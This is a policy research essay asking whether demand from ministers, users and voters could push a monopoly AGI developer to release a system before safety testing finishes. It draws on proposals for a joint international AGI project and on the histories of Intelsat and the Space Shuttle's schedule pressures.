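# Public and government demand for AI benefits as pressure to release without competitors

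## Why a developer with no competitor might still be pushed to release

A company or public body that has finished a new artificial intelligence (AI) system may hurry to release it because competitors might release first, or because people want what the system can do. Several companies build the most capable systems today, so both reasons are usually present and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Suppose instead that one developer builds them all and has finished a system that nobody else can match. Its safety staff want six more months of testing, but the health minister of the country that pays for the work wants the system in hospitals now, and so do patients who have heard what it can do. The developer might then release the system before the testing is finished, even though it has no competitor.

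Much of the case for having only one developer assumes that, without competitors, the developer would slow down. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, published William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which argues for at least a short monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill says a monopoly would give the developer "breathing space" to slow down, and he thinks that even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

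People inside the AI companies also see competition as the obstacle to slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the labs to two prisoners who would both gain from restraint but would each do better by breaking it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the reasoning that leads to this, in which a firm that slows down expects a rival to press ahead. Likewise, a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

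In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models this contest from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs cover that distance in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power each lab puts into research extends the time to 69 months and cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked scenario, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. However, the labs' payoff leaves out the services that customers receive, and the common rule takes no account of what consumers gain. The model therefore includes no customer, voter or minister who objects to the extra 51 months, though in reality somebody probably would.

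### Release, pressure and delay

Release means making a capability usable by people outside the developer, whether they are a few approved users or everyone. A developer that lends its system to ten hospitals has released it, under what is called restricted access, but one that uses the system only for its own research has not. A ministry counts as an outside user even if it funds the developer. Usage varies on this point. When Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether labs would keep a model internal, the researchers generally took "internal" to mean unavailable to the public and customers, but not necessarily to government agencies.

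*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies. A developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders an early copy and release publicly later, publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with hardly any. Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A developer that controls access can later cut off a hospital, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The minister in the example is asking for something close to controlled access.

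Slowing development and delaying release are separate decisions. In Gan's model, a lab uses whatever computing power it does not spend on research or safety to serve customers, so slowing its research leaves more for them. The developer with a finished system has already done the research and is deciding only who may use the system.

Rival pressure to release comes from fear of losing customers, security or standing to a competitor, while demand pressure comes from people who want the benefits. One minister can exert both, by wanting shorter hospital queues and by wanting them before a neighbouring country has them, so the distinction depends on motive. A Western developer whose monopoly covers only the West might still face rival pressure from a Chinese competitor.

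A foregone benefit is a good that people would have had if the developer had released its system earlier. It is visible when identifiable people know they are missing it. For example, a patient knows what she missed if her doctor tells her that the system could have read her scan in March. But if the system might have found a drug for someone's disease, neither that person nor anyone else knows about the loss. Visible losses seem much more likely to produce complaints. Visibility can also favour waiting, however, because a familiar argument about drug regulators holds that officials fear the errors people can see more than the errors they cannot.

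Tolerance for delay is how long voters and governments will accept a postponed release before they force a change. If they will accept more than six months, the safety staff get the six-month delay they want.

### How demand reaches the developer

Demand for a system pressures its developer to release it only if someone can withhold something the developer needs. Governments that control the developer's budget and board can do this, as can organised users and firms, and voters who put pressure on politicians.

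Governments have the most direct power over the developer. If they fund it, they can withhold next year's money, and if they sit on its board, they can refuse to reappoint a director who repeatedly opposes release. In a joint project, meaning a single developer that several states found, fund and govern, every member state has some of this power. States can also apply pressure from outside the project. MacAskill, who proposes such a project, notes that other countries could press the United States to join by withholding chips and the machines that make them, stopping their citizens from working on American AI projects, or closing their markets to American AI. He is discussing how to get the project founded, but a member tired of waiting for a release could make most of the same threats later.

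Some AI researchers already expect governments to step in. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about models able to speed up AI research itself. In seven interviews, government or regulatory intervention came up as a reason labs would fail to keep such models to themselves. One researcher at a leading company predicted that "the FBI would raid them". Others had slower measures in mind, such as evaluations and mandatory access for government agencies, which is very different from giving patients access. The evidence is thin because only 25 of the 182 invited researchers agreed to take part, and they were guessing about governments, which is not their field.

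Users of a monopoly cannot threaten to switch to a competitor, but organised users and firms can still refuse to buy from it, and sometimes they can also withhold resources it needs. In four of the interviews, the researchers pointed to the value of outside use, in part because labs know little about most fields other than AI. A hospital association could therefore put some pressure on a developer that wants results in medicine by refusing to supply records or test sites.

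Commey's model helps estimate how much longer users would wait without competitors. People whom a developer shuts out find an adequate substitute after a random time, and the rate at which they find one is the sum of the rates for several channels, including theft, independent development and releases by competitors. For defenders, the people who protect software and networks, the baseline rate is 0.70 a year, so the average wait is 1/0.70, or about 1.4 years. Commey does not divide that rate between the channels, but if competitors' releases made up half of it, removing them would double the wait to almost three years. A monopoly therefore takes away users' best threat, which is to switch to a competitor, and leaves more of them waiting, with nobody to complain to except the developer and its owners.

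Firms can also try to influence the rules. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies the conditions under which states might relax such an agreement, and expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet those conditions, whether or not doing so serves the conditions' purpose. A fixed end date, such as "six more months", avoids arguments about whether a condition has been met, but everyone who wants to influence the renewal then knows when to act.

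Voters have no direct power over the developer. They can vote against the politicians who do, but elections are years apart, and a six-month delay can easily fall between two of them. Voters probably have most of their influence through ministers who expect blame and act early to avoid it. This influence can also favour delay, because the votes of people who fear the system count as much as the votes of people who want it. Finke thinks public support for limits on AI is plausible in the countries with data, such as the United States and Britain, but notes that most proposed limits are meant to be temporary because of the benefits they give up.

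### The argument that a single developer would release less

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that competition gives companies a strong reason to improve their products, sell them early and cheaply, and reach as many buyers as they can. A single project would lack that reason, so they expect it would give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. They consider letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but doubt that this arrangement would last. Companies in a competitive market must sell to survive, whereas the project would be following a policy that its owners could drop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests that national projects have more incentive to deploy quickly than an American-led allied project with a clearer lead.

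A commenter on the note objected that a monopolist could charge far more than its running costs, and so would have every reason to sell. Davidson and Hadshar replied that it could earn that money by selling weaker models and keep the best ones for itself. The commenter mostly accepted this, but still maintained that income is a motive with or without competitors. The profit formula in Fudenberg and Koh has the same implication. A firm earns exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Without a rival, the βB term disappears but profit still grows with A, so holding back would still cost the firm income, though it would no longer let anyone else get ahead.

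Competition can also give a developer a reason to withhold a model. In 12 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers expected labs to keep the models in question to themselves because release would help other labs. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected these models to stay internal and only a fifth expected public release. A single developer would not have to worry about helping rivals. It would still be short of computing power, which came up in ten interviews as a reason to withhold, since chips used to serve customers are not available for research. Removing competition therefore weakens both the motives to release and the motives to withhold. Davidson and Hadshar are probably right about the net effect, given how well a monopolist could do with its second-best system, but the balance looks closer than their note suggests.

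Their argument concerns what the developer wants, but the minister in the example is not the developer. A developer with no competitor may lack a commercial motive to release, while its owners give it a political one. Access could then be lower on average but still come too early in some cases. For example, most users might get nothing for years, and then the system might be launched in hospitals before an election, with testing only half finished. The doubt about policy also applies here, because owners who can go back on a rule requiring the project to share can also go back on one requiring it to wait.

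Another commenter dismissed the issue of access, saying that "people can wait a few more years". Davidson and Hadshar replied that they were worried about the imbalance of power between those who have advanced AI and those who do not, rather than the wait itself. Neither side discussed whether people would agree to wait.

### Looking for evidence in other fields

Every frontier AI developer has competitors, so nobody can observe how long people would wait for one that had none. The interviews record what researchers expect while labs compete, and Gan's model doesn't include customers. The best remaining evidence comes from organizations in other fields that had few or no competitors and held something other people wanted.

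Four questions decide what such a case is worth:

- Who asked for release?
- What were they losing by waiting, and could they see it?
- What decision changed?
- Does a rival explain the change as well?

If a minister's anger changes nothing, it is still evidence of demand, and perhaps of the developer's ability to resist it. Whether rivals influenced a decision is usually the hardest question to answer, because governments seldom act from one motive. If fear of a competitor would have led to the same decision at the same time, the case gives little guidance about a developer without competitors.

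People who write about joint AGI projects often argue from precedent. According to *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, most have looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The paper proposes Intelsat as a closer match for a technology with mainly commercial uses. Such precedents can show that a pressure exists and how it is transmitted, but they are much worse at showing its strength or even its cause. Two commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's note, for example, explained the same sixty years of fusion research differently. One blamed the slow progress of fusion power on the centralisation of research, while the other thought it more likely that the field had centralised because fusion was hard.

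The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. Finke borrows an idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, in which states committed to research before committing to binding limits. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so there was time to do this. AI development is fast and exponential, and Finke would want the limits in place from the start. Tolerance for delay may not carry over from other technologies either. If people once accepted a two-year wait for one of them, they might be less patient with an AI system whose successors become more useful every few months, or more patient if it frightens them.

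Historical cases can also make people look less patient than they are, because delays that caused a row tend to be better documented, through hearings and newspaper stories, than delays everybody accepted. Governments also had leverage in cases where they were paying for a satellite or a vaccine, since they could stop paying. They might not have it with AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would effectively become a world government, in which case ministers and voters who wanted something from it might have nothing left to withhold.

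## Intelsat and the AGI project modelled on it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in August 1964. They put up the capital, paid for the circuits they used and shared the returns. Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up, managed the system and answered to a committee of the members.

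For several years no other organisation offered an international satellite service. The United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), and the Europeans were several years away from launching one on their own rocket. American officials used this lead to keep rivals out. Under a policy in the *National Security Action Memoranda*, countries that wanted American help launching a satellite could not use it in ways inconsistent with a single global system.

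According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), Intelsat's founders planned to have a satellite in synchronous orbit in 1965 and basic global coverage in late 1967. A satellite in synchronous orbit circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same region. The first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965. Comsat had ordered it before the members signed the agreement, so the members had little influence over the launch date. Early in 1969, according to *Intelsat Conference Public Relations* (1969), satellites served the Atlantic and Pacific but not yet the Indian Ocean. They covered every continent later that year, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing.

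The global network was therefore more than a year late, and the members seem to have tolerated the delay. They took management away from Comsat in the 1970s, but *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* describes this as part of a reduction in American control that the United States had expected from the start.

### Who wanted the satellites quickly

The American government wanted the satellite system built quickly. The first of the eight aims in the State Department's paper was to get a system operating "as soon as possible". The delegates who took the paper to a meeting with European governments in Rome were to look for partners without delaying Comsat's schedule, and not to let Soviet reluctance hold up the system. Congress had already told Comsat to build the network "as expeditiously as practicable", according to a company history (COMSAT, 1978).

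American negotiators also got a rule that made it difficult for European governments to delay the satellites. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes on the committee. For 14 kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the larger contracts, it needed partners with another 12.5 percentage points. But if a decision affected the 1965 or 1967 target and the committee had not settled it within 60 days, the requirement could fall to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States could then go ahead without any European votes.

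Countries with poor cable links had the most to gain from an early start. The founding agreement begins by citing a United Nations resolution that satellite communications should reach all nations "as soon as practicable", and in 1969 Malaysia's delegate strongly supported that principle, according to the *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Support for a principle is weak evidence of pressure, and countries' spending is a better measure of how much they wanted the service. A country needed a ground station to use the satellites, and by early 1969, 23 stations were operating, 20 were under construction and 20 more were planned. Comsat had 73 circuits on full-time lease at the end of 1966 and 941 two years later, when its satellites were almost full.

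These figures show that people wanted the service once it existed, but not that they would have forced anyone to provide it sooner. Telephone administrations probably knew which calls they could not connect, but a family that had never expected to telephone another continent would have been less aware of what it was missing.

The clearest complaint about waiting came from inside the American government. In May 1964 Chet Holifield, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on military operations, wrote to President Johnson in a letter since published by the US State Department. The Pentagon had been ready to build its own satellite system but had held back since October 1963 while it discussed sharing Comsat's. Holifield warned that waiting for Comsat to choose a system would set the Pentagon back a year or more, and he cited the Cuban missile crisis as proof of how bad the government's communications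 were. He wanted the Pentagon to build a separate system without further delay, and the military eventually got its own.

Holifield could name the users, the loss and the remedy, which makes this the best example in Intelsat's early history of a customer refusing to wait for a monopoly. However, the military wanted better communications because it feared war with the Soviet Union, so the demand came largely from rivalry. Few customers have the same remedy, either. A health ministry could not build its own AGI, and if it could, the AGI project would no longer have a monopoly.

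### Whether the Europeans wanted to go slower

European governments had reasons to prefer a slower pace. Several wanted to protect the cable and radio networks that linked them to their colonies and former colonies, and a system bought in 1964 would be almost entirely American. By the later 1960s, according to a European Space Agency history, they were looking for a space policy that would help their aerospace and electronics firms compete.

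Yet the records of 1964 show the Europeans bargaining about control and hardly at all about time. The State Department expected them to press for assurances that the United States would not monopolise the system indefinitely. In March they wanted to start negotiating within weeks, but Comsat, which was busy preparing to sell shares, put them off. They replied by asking for an early informal conference and insisted on negotiating as a group. The 60-day rule suggests that the Americans feared European delay, but it is not evidence that the Europeans had asked for delay.

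They did get a clause on contracts, which required the committee and Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread the work among member countries in rough proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timely performance. A European firm that needed two extra years to develop a satellite would have lost on timely performance, so the clause put the timetable ahead of European industry. The *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) record that the British delegation still called the arrangement satisfactory and praised an Italian analysis which concluded that every member benefited. Other members were less content. In the early 1970s Intelsat still spent 92 percent of its money in the United States, which had provided 52 percent of the capital.

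### Cold War rivalry and demand for service

Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides what the United States could do to win the space race. The answers he accepted included a global satellite system and the moon landing. His government wanted a quick success in a field where it was ahead, and to reach developing countries before communism spread to them.

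Competition for customers had much less to do with it. American officials knew that Soviet satellite technology lagged behind their own, and the Soviet Union had little need for an international network because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. It set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, only in 1971, and Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* set an experimental first stage that lasted until the end of 1973. Intelsat did face competition from undersea cables. Telephone companies planned a large increase in transatlantic capacity by 1966, and the American government wanted satellites in service before the new cables could take the business.

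In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told its regulator that it planned a satellite system of its own. It intended to use medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs more of them and much more expensive ground stations. The technology was further advanced than synchronous satellites, and *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* judges that letting AT&T go ahead would probably have been the fastest way to an international service. But most calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The government chose the slower route because it would reach those countries, and callers across the Atlantic may have waited longer as a result.

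Even without the Cold War, somebody would probably have sold satellite calls across the Atlantic in the 1960s, since AT&T was preparing to do it. Global coverage by 1969 is much harder to explain without it. Intelsat therefore shows that an organisation with no direct competitor can move very urgently, but most of the urgency came from the US government, which was competing with the Soviet Union. Demand for the service gave the project paying customers, but there is little sign that it set the timetable.

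### What an "Intelsat for AGI" would promise

William MacAskill's proposal for Forethought takes its working name, weighted votes and interim treaty from Intelsat. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it worthwhile if the developers gain enough of a lead to stop and start as they choose.

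The project would need to offer other countries something in return for giving up frontier training. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips. Non-members that kept to the rules, which MacAskill calls countries "in good standing", would share 10 percent of the equity. They would split half of this equally and half by population. They would also get cheap, restricted access to the project's models through an API, which lets outsiders use a model while it stays on the developer's computers. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI.

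Under the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix, countries in good standing may buy access only to models that the project has "chosen to make open-access". If the project kept its best model to itself for two years, it would not be breaking the treaty. The other countries would have an obvious reason to complain, since they had agreed not to train a competing model and kept to that.

### Who could release a model, and who could stop it

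Most decisions in the project would need a simple majority, which the United States alone would have with 52 percent of the equity. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would be a major decision, which in the main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

Suppose first that all the equity carries votes. The United States has 52 percent, the other eight founders have 15 percent together, countries in good standing have 10 percent, and later investors have 23 percent. Two thirds is 66.7 percent, so the United States needs another 14.7 points, slightly more than it needed in early Intelsat. If all eight other founders agree, the total reaches 67 percent and the release goes ahead, even if every other country votes against it. If one founder with an average share of about 1.9 percent refuses, the total falls to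 65.1 percent and the others must find votes elsewhere.

Blocking a release is easier than forcing one. The United States can block any release, because everybody else together holds only 48 percent of the equity. Any four founders can also block one, since that leaves only five in favour. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would hold just 7.5 percent of the equity. Nobody can force a release alone. The United States would need at least five other founders, and with equal shares those six would hold 61.4 percent, which is still 5.3 points short of the threshold.

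These sums change because some equity carries no votes. Companies and individuals may buy part of the 23 percent, but only countries can vote. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote with their 10 percent, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If shares without votes drop out of the count, the American position becomes much stronger:

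| Equity that carries votes | Total | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23% for later investors | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If at least 22 percent of the equity carries no votes, the United States alone has two thirds of the votes. This could happen on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23 percent. Under the main proposal, the United States would still need the support of five other founders. But the draft treaty omits the requirement for two thirds of the founders and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Read literally, it would let the United States release a model alone whenever enough equity was unsold or held by companies. Amendments need the same two thirds, so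 the United States could also rewrite the treaty alone.

The draft can also be read the opposite way. MacAskill writes that the United States gets 52 percent of the votes, which could mean that the total stays at 100 even if some shareholders cannot vote. If neither companies nor countries in good standing can vote, only 67 percent of the votes can be cast, and a release needs 66.7 percent. Any founder with more than a third of a percent could then block it, probably including New Zealand. Depending on how the lawyers count shares that cannot vote, the draft therefore lets either one country approve a release alone or nearly any founder block one. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to fix but also easy to miss in a hurried negotiation.

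Technical controls might matter more than the treaty. MacAskill wants, if feasible, to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. These controls would restore the founders' check that the draft treaty omits, at least until the founders first unlocked the weights.

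### Whether the owners would wait

Investors in the project would earn money when it sold access or licensed its technology, so a delay would cost them money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the investors had put in that much at a 5 percent annual cost of capital, a six-month delay would cost them about $25 billion, excluding lost sales. The American share would be $13 billion. Each of the smaller founders would lose less than half a billion dollars, again assuming they hold equal shares.

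This arithmetic favours the people who want to wait, because the four founders who could block a release would bear only 7.5 percent of the financial cost of blocking it. But governments want more than returns on equity. Britain's hospitals would gain about as much from the system whether the British government owned 2 percent of the project or 20 percent. Early access is probably worth far more to a small founder than early dividends, and a health minister would notice the access more than the dividends.

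Companies without votes could still apply pressure. The project would sell its 23 percent in stages to pay for successive training runs, and investors who had seen no return from the last run could decline to fund the next. Countries in good standing could apply pressure more crudely, by leaving the arrangement and training models themselves, which would give the developer a competitor again.

The voting rule protects against this sort of impatience when the founders disagree. A model stays inside the project until a large majority agrees to release it, so doubtful members can block a release by withholding their consent. The rule does much less when all the founders want to release it. Every founder would receive both profits and access, so six governments facing elections and long hospital queues might easily agree to release a model.

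A member that can block a release can also demand something in return for its consent. In 1964 the Europeans used their bargaining position to win a clause on contracts and a promise to renegotiate, and a founder of the AGI project might vote for release in return for a data centre. States that wanted speed could also ask for something like Intelsat's 60-day rule. MacAskill's proposal has no such rule, but its list of major decisions, unlike Intelsat's, leaves out budgets, so the United States might be able to cut the money for testing by simple majority. As a safeguard, a supermajority would have to agree the project's scaling policy, which would set the safety measures that development must follow.

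### Other plans for joint projects

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes a European AI institution. The earlier *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) put its cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Unlike a single developer, the institution would compete with American and Chinese developers, but its members would make similar demands of it. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to improve Europe's economy and security "from day one", even if it builds the most advanced systems only later.

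The institution would at first publish the weights of its models. When models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to approved firms in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them. This last stage would give the tightest control, but according to the proposal it could also bring in more money than the institution needs, which member countries could then share. The members' financial interest in release might therefore be greatest for the models that most need caution. A board of national representatives would approve major decisions about release. Votes would be partly weighted by investment, and the largest decisions would need a supermajority.

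The plan also reserves at least a quarter of the institution's resources for fundamental research, because its designers fear a drift towards "quick wins and immediate applications". They evidently expect pressure for visible results. MacAskill's proposal protects the release decision but has no comparable reserve for research.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. Belfield expects allies and companies to demand clear terms of access and benefit-sharing before they invest, and they could leave if they were unhappy. However, no group of allies could veto a release. The partnership would grow in steps, with a decision about the next computing cluster every one or two years. At each decision,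 investors could ask what they had gained from the previous cluster, and it would be awkward for the partnership to answer that the model was still in testing.

Finke gives the creation of a global project as one possible condition for relaxing limits on AI, but points out that such a project would still need rules for its own restrictions. The paper recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke includes a right to withdraw at four months' notice mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if there were no such country.

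A deadlock would block release in MacAskill's project, where the model stays internal until enough members vote to release it. Under Finke's agreement, a deadlock would end the limits, which lapse unless the parties agree to extend them, so a government that had lost patience would only have to refuse an extension.

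## The Space Shuttle and promised flight rates

Governments can press a developer through its board, but a developer can also create the pressure itself by promising more than it can safely deliver. NASA, the American space agency, did this with the Space Shuttle, a reusable winged spacecraft that first flew in 1981. NASA had no American competitor in carrying astronauts, and for several years government policy also gave it most of the country's satellites to launch. Investigators examined whether the schedule had contributed to the accidents that killed two Shuttle crews, in 1986 and 2003.

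### How NASA won approval

At the end of the 1960s, NASA wanted to build a series of space stations and send people to Mars, with the Shuttle as a ferry. President Nixon rejected these plans, which left the Shuttle without a destination. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA then argued on economic grounds that each launch would become much cheaper if one reusable vehicle carried every government and private payload. The argument depended on about 50 flights a year, which NASA could fill only if the Defense Department put its satellites on the Shuttle.

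The military wanted a large cargo bay and a design that needed big wings and a stronger heat shield, while the White House budget office limited NASA's development spending. In early 1972, NASA's leaders promised to meet every requirement for $5.15 billion and to fly the Shuttle for $7.7 million a flight, although many budget officials knew that NASA's studies were too optimistic. NASA chose solid-fuel boosters because they cost less to develop, although they cost more to operate.

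Nixon approved the Shuttle largely because he wanted aerospace jobs in key states in an election year, and because NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, had told the White House it was "unthinkable" that other countries should have people in space while America did not. The cost estimates had little to do with his decision, but his budget aides and Congress remembered them.

In July 1982, after four test flights, President Reagan made the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian government missions and announced that it would be "fully operational" from the next flight. The announcement came early partly because NASA wanted approval for a space station, which it could not get while the Shuttle still counted as experimental. A year later, NASA's administrator, James Beggs, used the Shuttle's operational status to argue for funding the station.

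The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) sets out the costs that made the number of flights so important. NASA spent about $1.2 billion a year on staff and facilities regardless of how often the Shuttle flew, plus about $60 million per flight. Flying 24 times a year instead of nine would have cut the average cost per flight from about $193 million to $110 million, but raised the total annual cost from $1.74 billion to $2.64 billion. NASA therefore needed more money from Congress to make each flight cheaper.

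On these figures, no flight rate could have met the original promise. $7.7 million in 1971 was worth roughly $20 million in 1985 after inflation, a third of the committee's estimate of the cost of one additional flight.

### Falling behind the plan

NASA lowered its forecasts repeatedly and still missed them:

| Fiscal year | Flights forecast in 1976 | Flights planned in August 1983 | Flights achieved |
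|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 1985 | 58 | 12 | 8 |

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, its highest annual total up to then. It scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, doubted that NASA could have flown even the 15.

NASA was running out of spare parts for the Shuttle. It should have had 50,000 items in stock by early 1986 but had received only 32,000, partly because managers had cut $83.3 million from a $285.3 million logistics budget. Technicians therefore took parts from one Shuttle to use in another. They did this for 45 of about 300 required parts before Challenger's last flight, and each removal risked damage. Horace Lamberth, who directed Shuttle engineering at the Kennedy Space Center, thought the shortage would have stopped flights that spring.

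Crew training was a second bottleneck. NASA had two simulators, which could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Late changes to cargo and crews also delayed the training software. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the Rogers Commission that if the accident had not happened, someone would soon have had to demand a delay because a crew was not ready.

Customers caused some of these late changes. NASA usually agreed when satellite owners asked to change their launch dates, and it never charged them the penalties it could have imposed. One such request changed the cargo of four flights. NASA also made late additions to two crews, adding a senator to one and a member of the House of Representatives to the other. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at the Johnson Space Center, said his staff had complained about late changes but that the "political aspects" outweighed their objections.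 Accommodating these customers and politicians took staff time away from preparing later flights.

### The decision to launch Challenger

Each booster consisted of several segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against burning gas. From December 1982, NASA listed the seals as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After a 1985 inspection showed that gas had eroded a secondary seal, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. The constraint formally barred flights until managers resolved or waived the problem, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

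On 27 January 1986 crosswinds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch until the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F (–6°C) overnight. NASA's managers discussed what the cold would do to water systems at the launch pad, but nobody at their 2 p.m. meeting mentioned the seals.

Half an hour later, Robert Ebeling gathered his fellow engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters. They had no data on seals anywhere near that cold. At 5:45 p.m., Florida time, Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and that Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, should be told. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

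A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented the history of damage to the seals, and the company advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. When they returned, management had reversed the advice, although the engineers still opposed launching. According to the Online Ethics Center, Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, changed his vote because of pressure from both NASA and Thiokol's management.

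The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand that Rockwell, which built the Shuttle's orbiters, considered the ice on the launch pad unsafe. Challenger took off late the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

### How much the schedule explains

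The Rogers Commission blamed the decision to launch mainly on poor communication and on a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior officials. It also criticised what it called a "silent safety program", because nobody had invited a safety representative to the calls with Thiokol. It found no evidence of outside pressure on the people who approved the launch, and all the main participants denied any such pressure under oath. Investigators also found no plan for a live link with the crew during the President's State of the Union address, which reporters had heard the White House wanted.

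The Commission treated the flight rate as a strain on the whole programme. The House committee went further, concluding that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It accepted that Congress and the administration had helped to create the pressure. But it still thought the main problem was years of poor technical decisions. Engineers had briefed NASA headquarters on the seals in August 1985, and NASA chose to keep flying during a 27-month repair programme.

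The promised flight rate could have influenced NASA even without a telephone call from Washington on the night of 27 January. Grounding the Shuttle in 1985 to redesign the joint would have wrecked the 1986 schedule, and the House committee believed that NASA might have done it if it had been under less pressure. The evidence that the schedule discouraged a long halt is therefore stronger than the evidence that it settled the argument with Thiokol.

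Competition also played some part. By 1982, Europe's Ariane rocket was taking commercial satellites from the Shuttle. NASA charged commercial customers $42 million for launches that cost the agency more than three times as much. The Columbia board names Ariane as another reason for declaring the Shuttle operational so early, and competition may also explain why NASA was willing to rearrange flights for satellite owners.

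But competition from Ariane cannot explain the original flight rates. NASA was arguing for 50 flights a year before the Europeans decided to build Ariane in 1973, and it made the forecasts of 49 and 58 flights three years before Ariane first flew. Rivalry with other countries helped win Nixon's approval, but the number of flights came from the economic case NASA made to the budget office.

After the Challenger accident, NASA did not fly the Shuttle for 32 months. Reagan took commercial satellites off it in August 1986, and the Defense Department moved nearly all its future satellites to other rockets. The government tolerated a much longer delay than NASA's earlier haste would suggest, though seven people had just died and the government had other ways to launch satellites.

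### Columbia and the date for the space station

By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA was "on probation" with the White House and Congress. To regain their confidence, NASA promised to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the station, on 19 February 2004. If it missed the date, it risked losing support for enlarging the station. Unlike drug regulators' review deadlines, the date was not set by law, and managers at first assumed they could move it for a good reason.

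The plan was realistic when NASA adopted it. But in the summer of 2002, technical faults grounded the fleet, and NASA eventually needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Managers reduced some tests, scheduled work over the holidays and arranged to hire a third shift. Headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the February target for launching Node 2. In December they estimated that the launch would probably be one or two months late, but they kept the target.

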